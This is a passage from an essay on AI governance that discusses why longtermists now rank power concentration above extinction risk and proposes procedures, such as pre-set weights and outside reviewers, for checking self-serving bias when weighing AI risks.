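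Many longtermists now worry less about extinction and more about power concentration than they did a decade ago, and the small poll in February 2026 that put power concentration first fits this pattern. People who have tried to explain the shift give several good reasons for it:

- AI systems understand human intentions better than many researchers expected, which makes alignment look more achievable.
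- AI is progressing quickly, but not so suddenly that ambitious people have no time to plan how to control it.
- The US government respects the separation of powers less than they had hoped, and it opposes many safety laws.

Some of the causes have less to do with evidence. The struggle over OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI leaders vivid, although informed people learned little from it that they could not have guessed. A power grab seems plausible to more people than human extinction does, so talking about power makes it easier to win allies. People in a small community also pick up one another's priorities without examining all the arguments.

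One way to tell whether opinions are based on evidence or fashion is to see whether they change when new evidence contradicts them. The February poll came before the Hugging Face attack, which was a reason to worry more about misalignment. If the same people were polled again and none had moved towards misalignment, that would suggest the ranking was partly fashion. It would not be proof, because some respondents may have expected such an attack, and others may have become more worried about AI companies at the same time.

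The opposite mistake is also possible. Longtermists may have focused on extinction for years partly because their friends did, in which case the shift corrects an old bias.

### Checks on the weighing

Telling people about self-serving bias did not reduce it in the experiments, so a statement of interests probably does little to improve an analyst's own judgement, although it helps readers decide how far to trust the analyst. The following procedures should do more to reduce the bias.

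**The weights should be set before anyone sees the results.** In the worked example, the best option changes at *s* = 0.44. No one could justify 0.43 over 0.45, so a person who can see the totals can pick the *s* that favors the option they want. One group could write down *s* and the weight on misuse, with reasons, while a separate group estimates the probabilities. Anyone who wants to change a figure later should have to name the new evidence. This won't remove the bias completely, because experienced people know that a high *s* counts against a single project.

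**Listing the weaknesses of one's own case** is the only procedure here that Babcock and colleagues tested. A company that favours restricted access could write the strongest case that it would abuse its position, and a government that favours a single project could describe how officials might misuse it. The exercise worked when people had to name specific weaknesses, so admitting in general terms that one could be wrong would probably be a poor substitute.

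**People weighing these risks can ask whether the same argument would persuade them if a rival made it.** Amodei argues that Anthropic does more to pull other companies towards safe practices when it is in the lead. An Anthropic employee could imagine Meta or xAI making the same argument for staying in front. If it no longer seems convincing, the employee should look for a difference between the companies that outsiders can verify, such as a board that has the power to remove the chief executive. Officials who want a single project can imagine their political opponents running it, which may well happen after the next election.

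**Those doing the weighing should bring in outside reviewers and rerun the calculation with their figures.** Suppose a government sets *s* at 0.3 and prefers a single project because its loss is 12.0 points, against 12.7 for licensed projects. Outside reviewers put the chance of a power grab under a single project at 15%, instead of the government's 12%. That raises the single project's loss to 12.9 points, so licensed projects now have the lower loss. The government's preference then depends on its estimate of its own trustworthiness, and it should have to defend that estimate in public.

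Reviewers have interests too. An evaluator that relies on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, and a government inspector may gain authority by finding problems. It helps if the organisation under review doesn't choose its reviewers, and if they can publish their findings without its approval. It also helps to have reviewers with opposing interests. A panel that included someone from a rival company and someone chosen by the legislative opposition would have members with good reasons to look for each kind of error.
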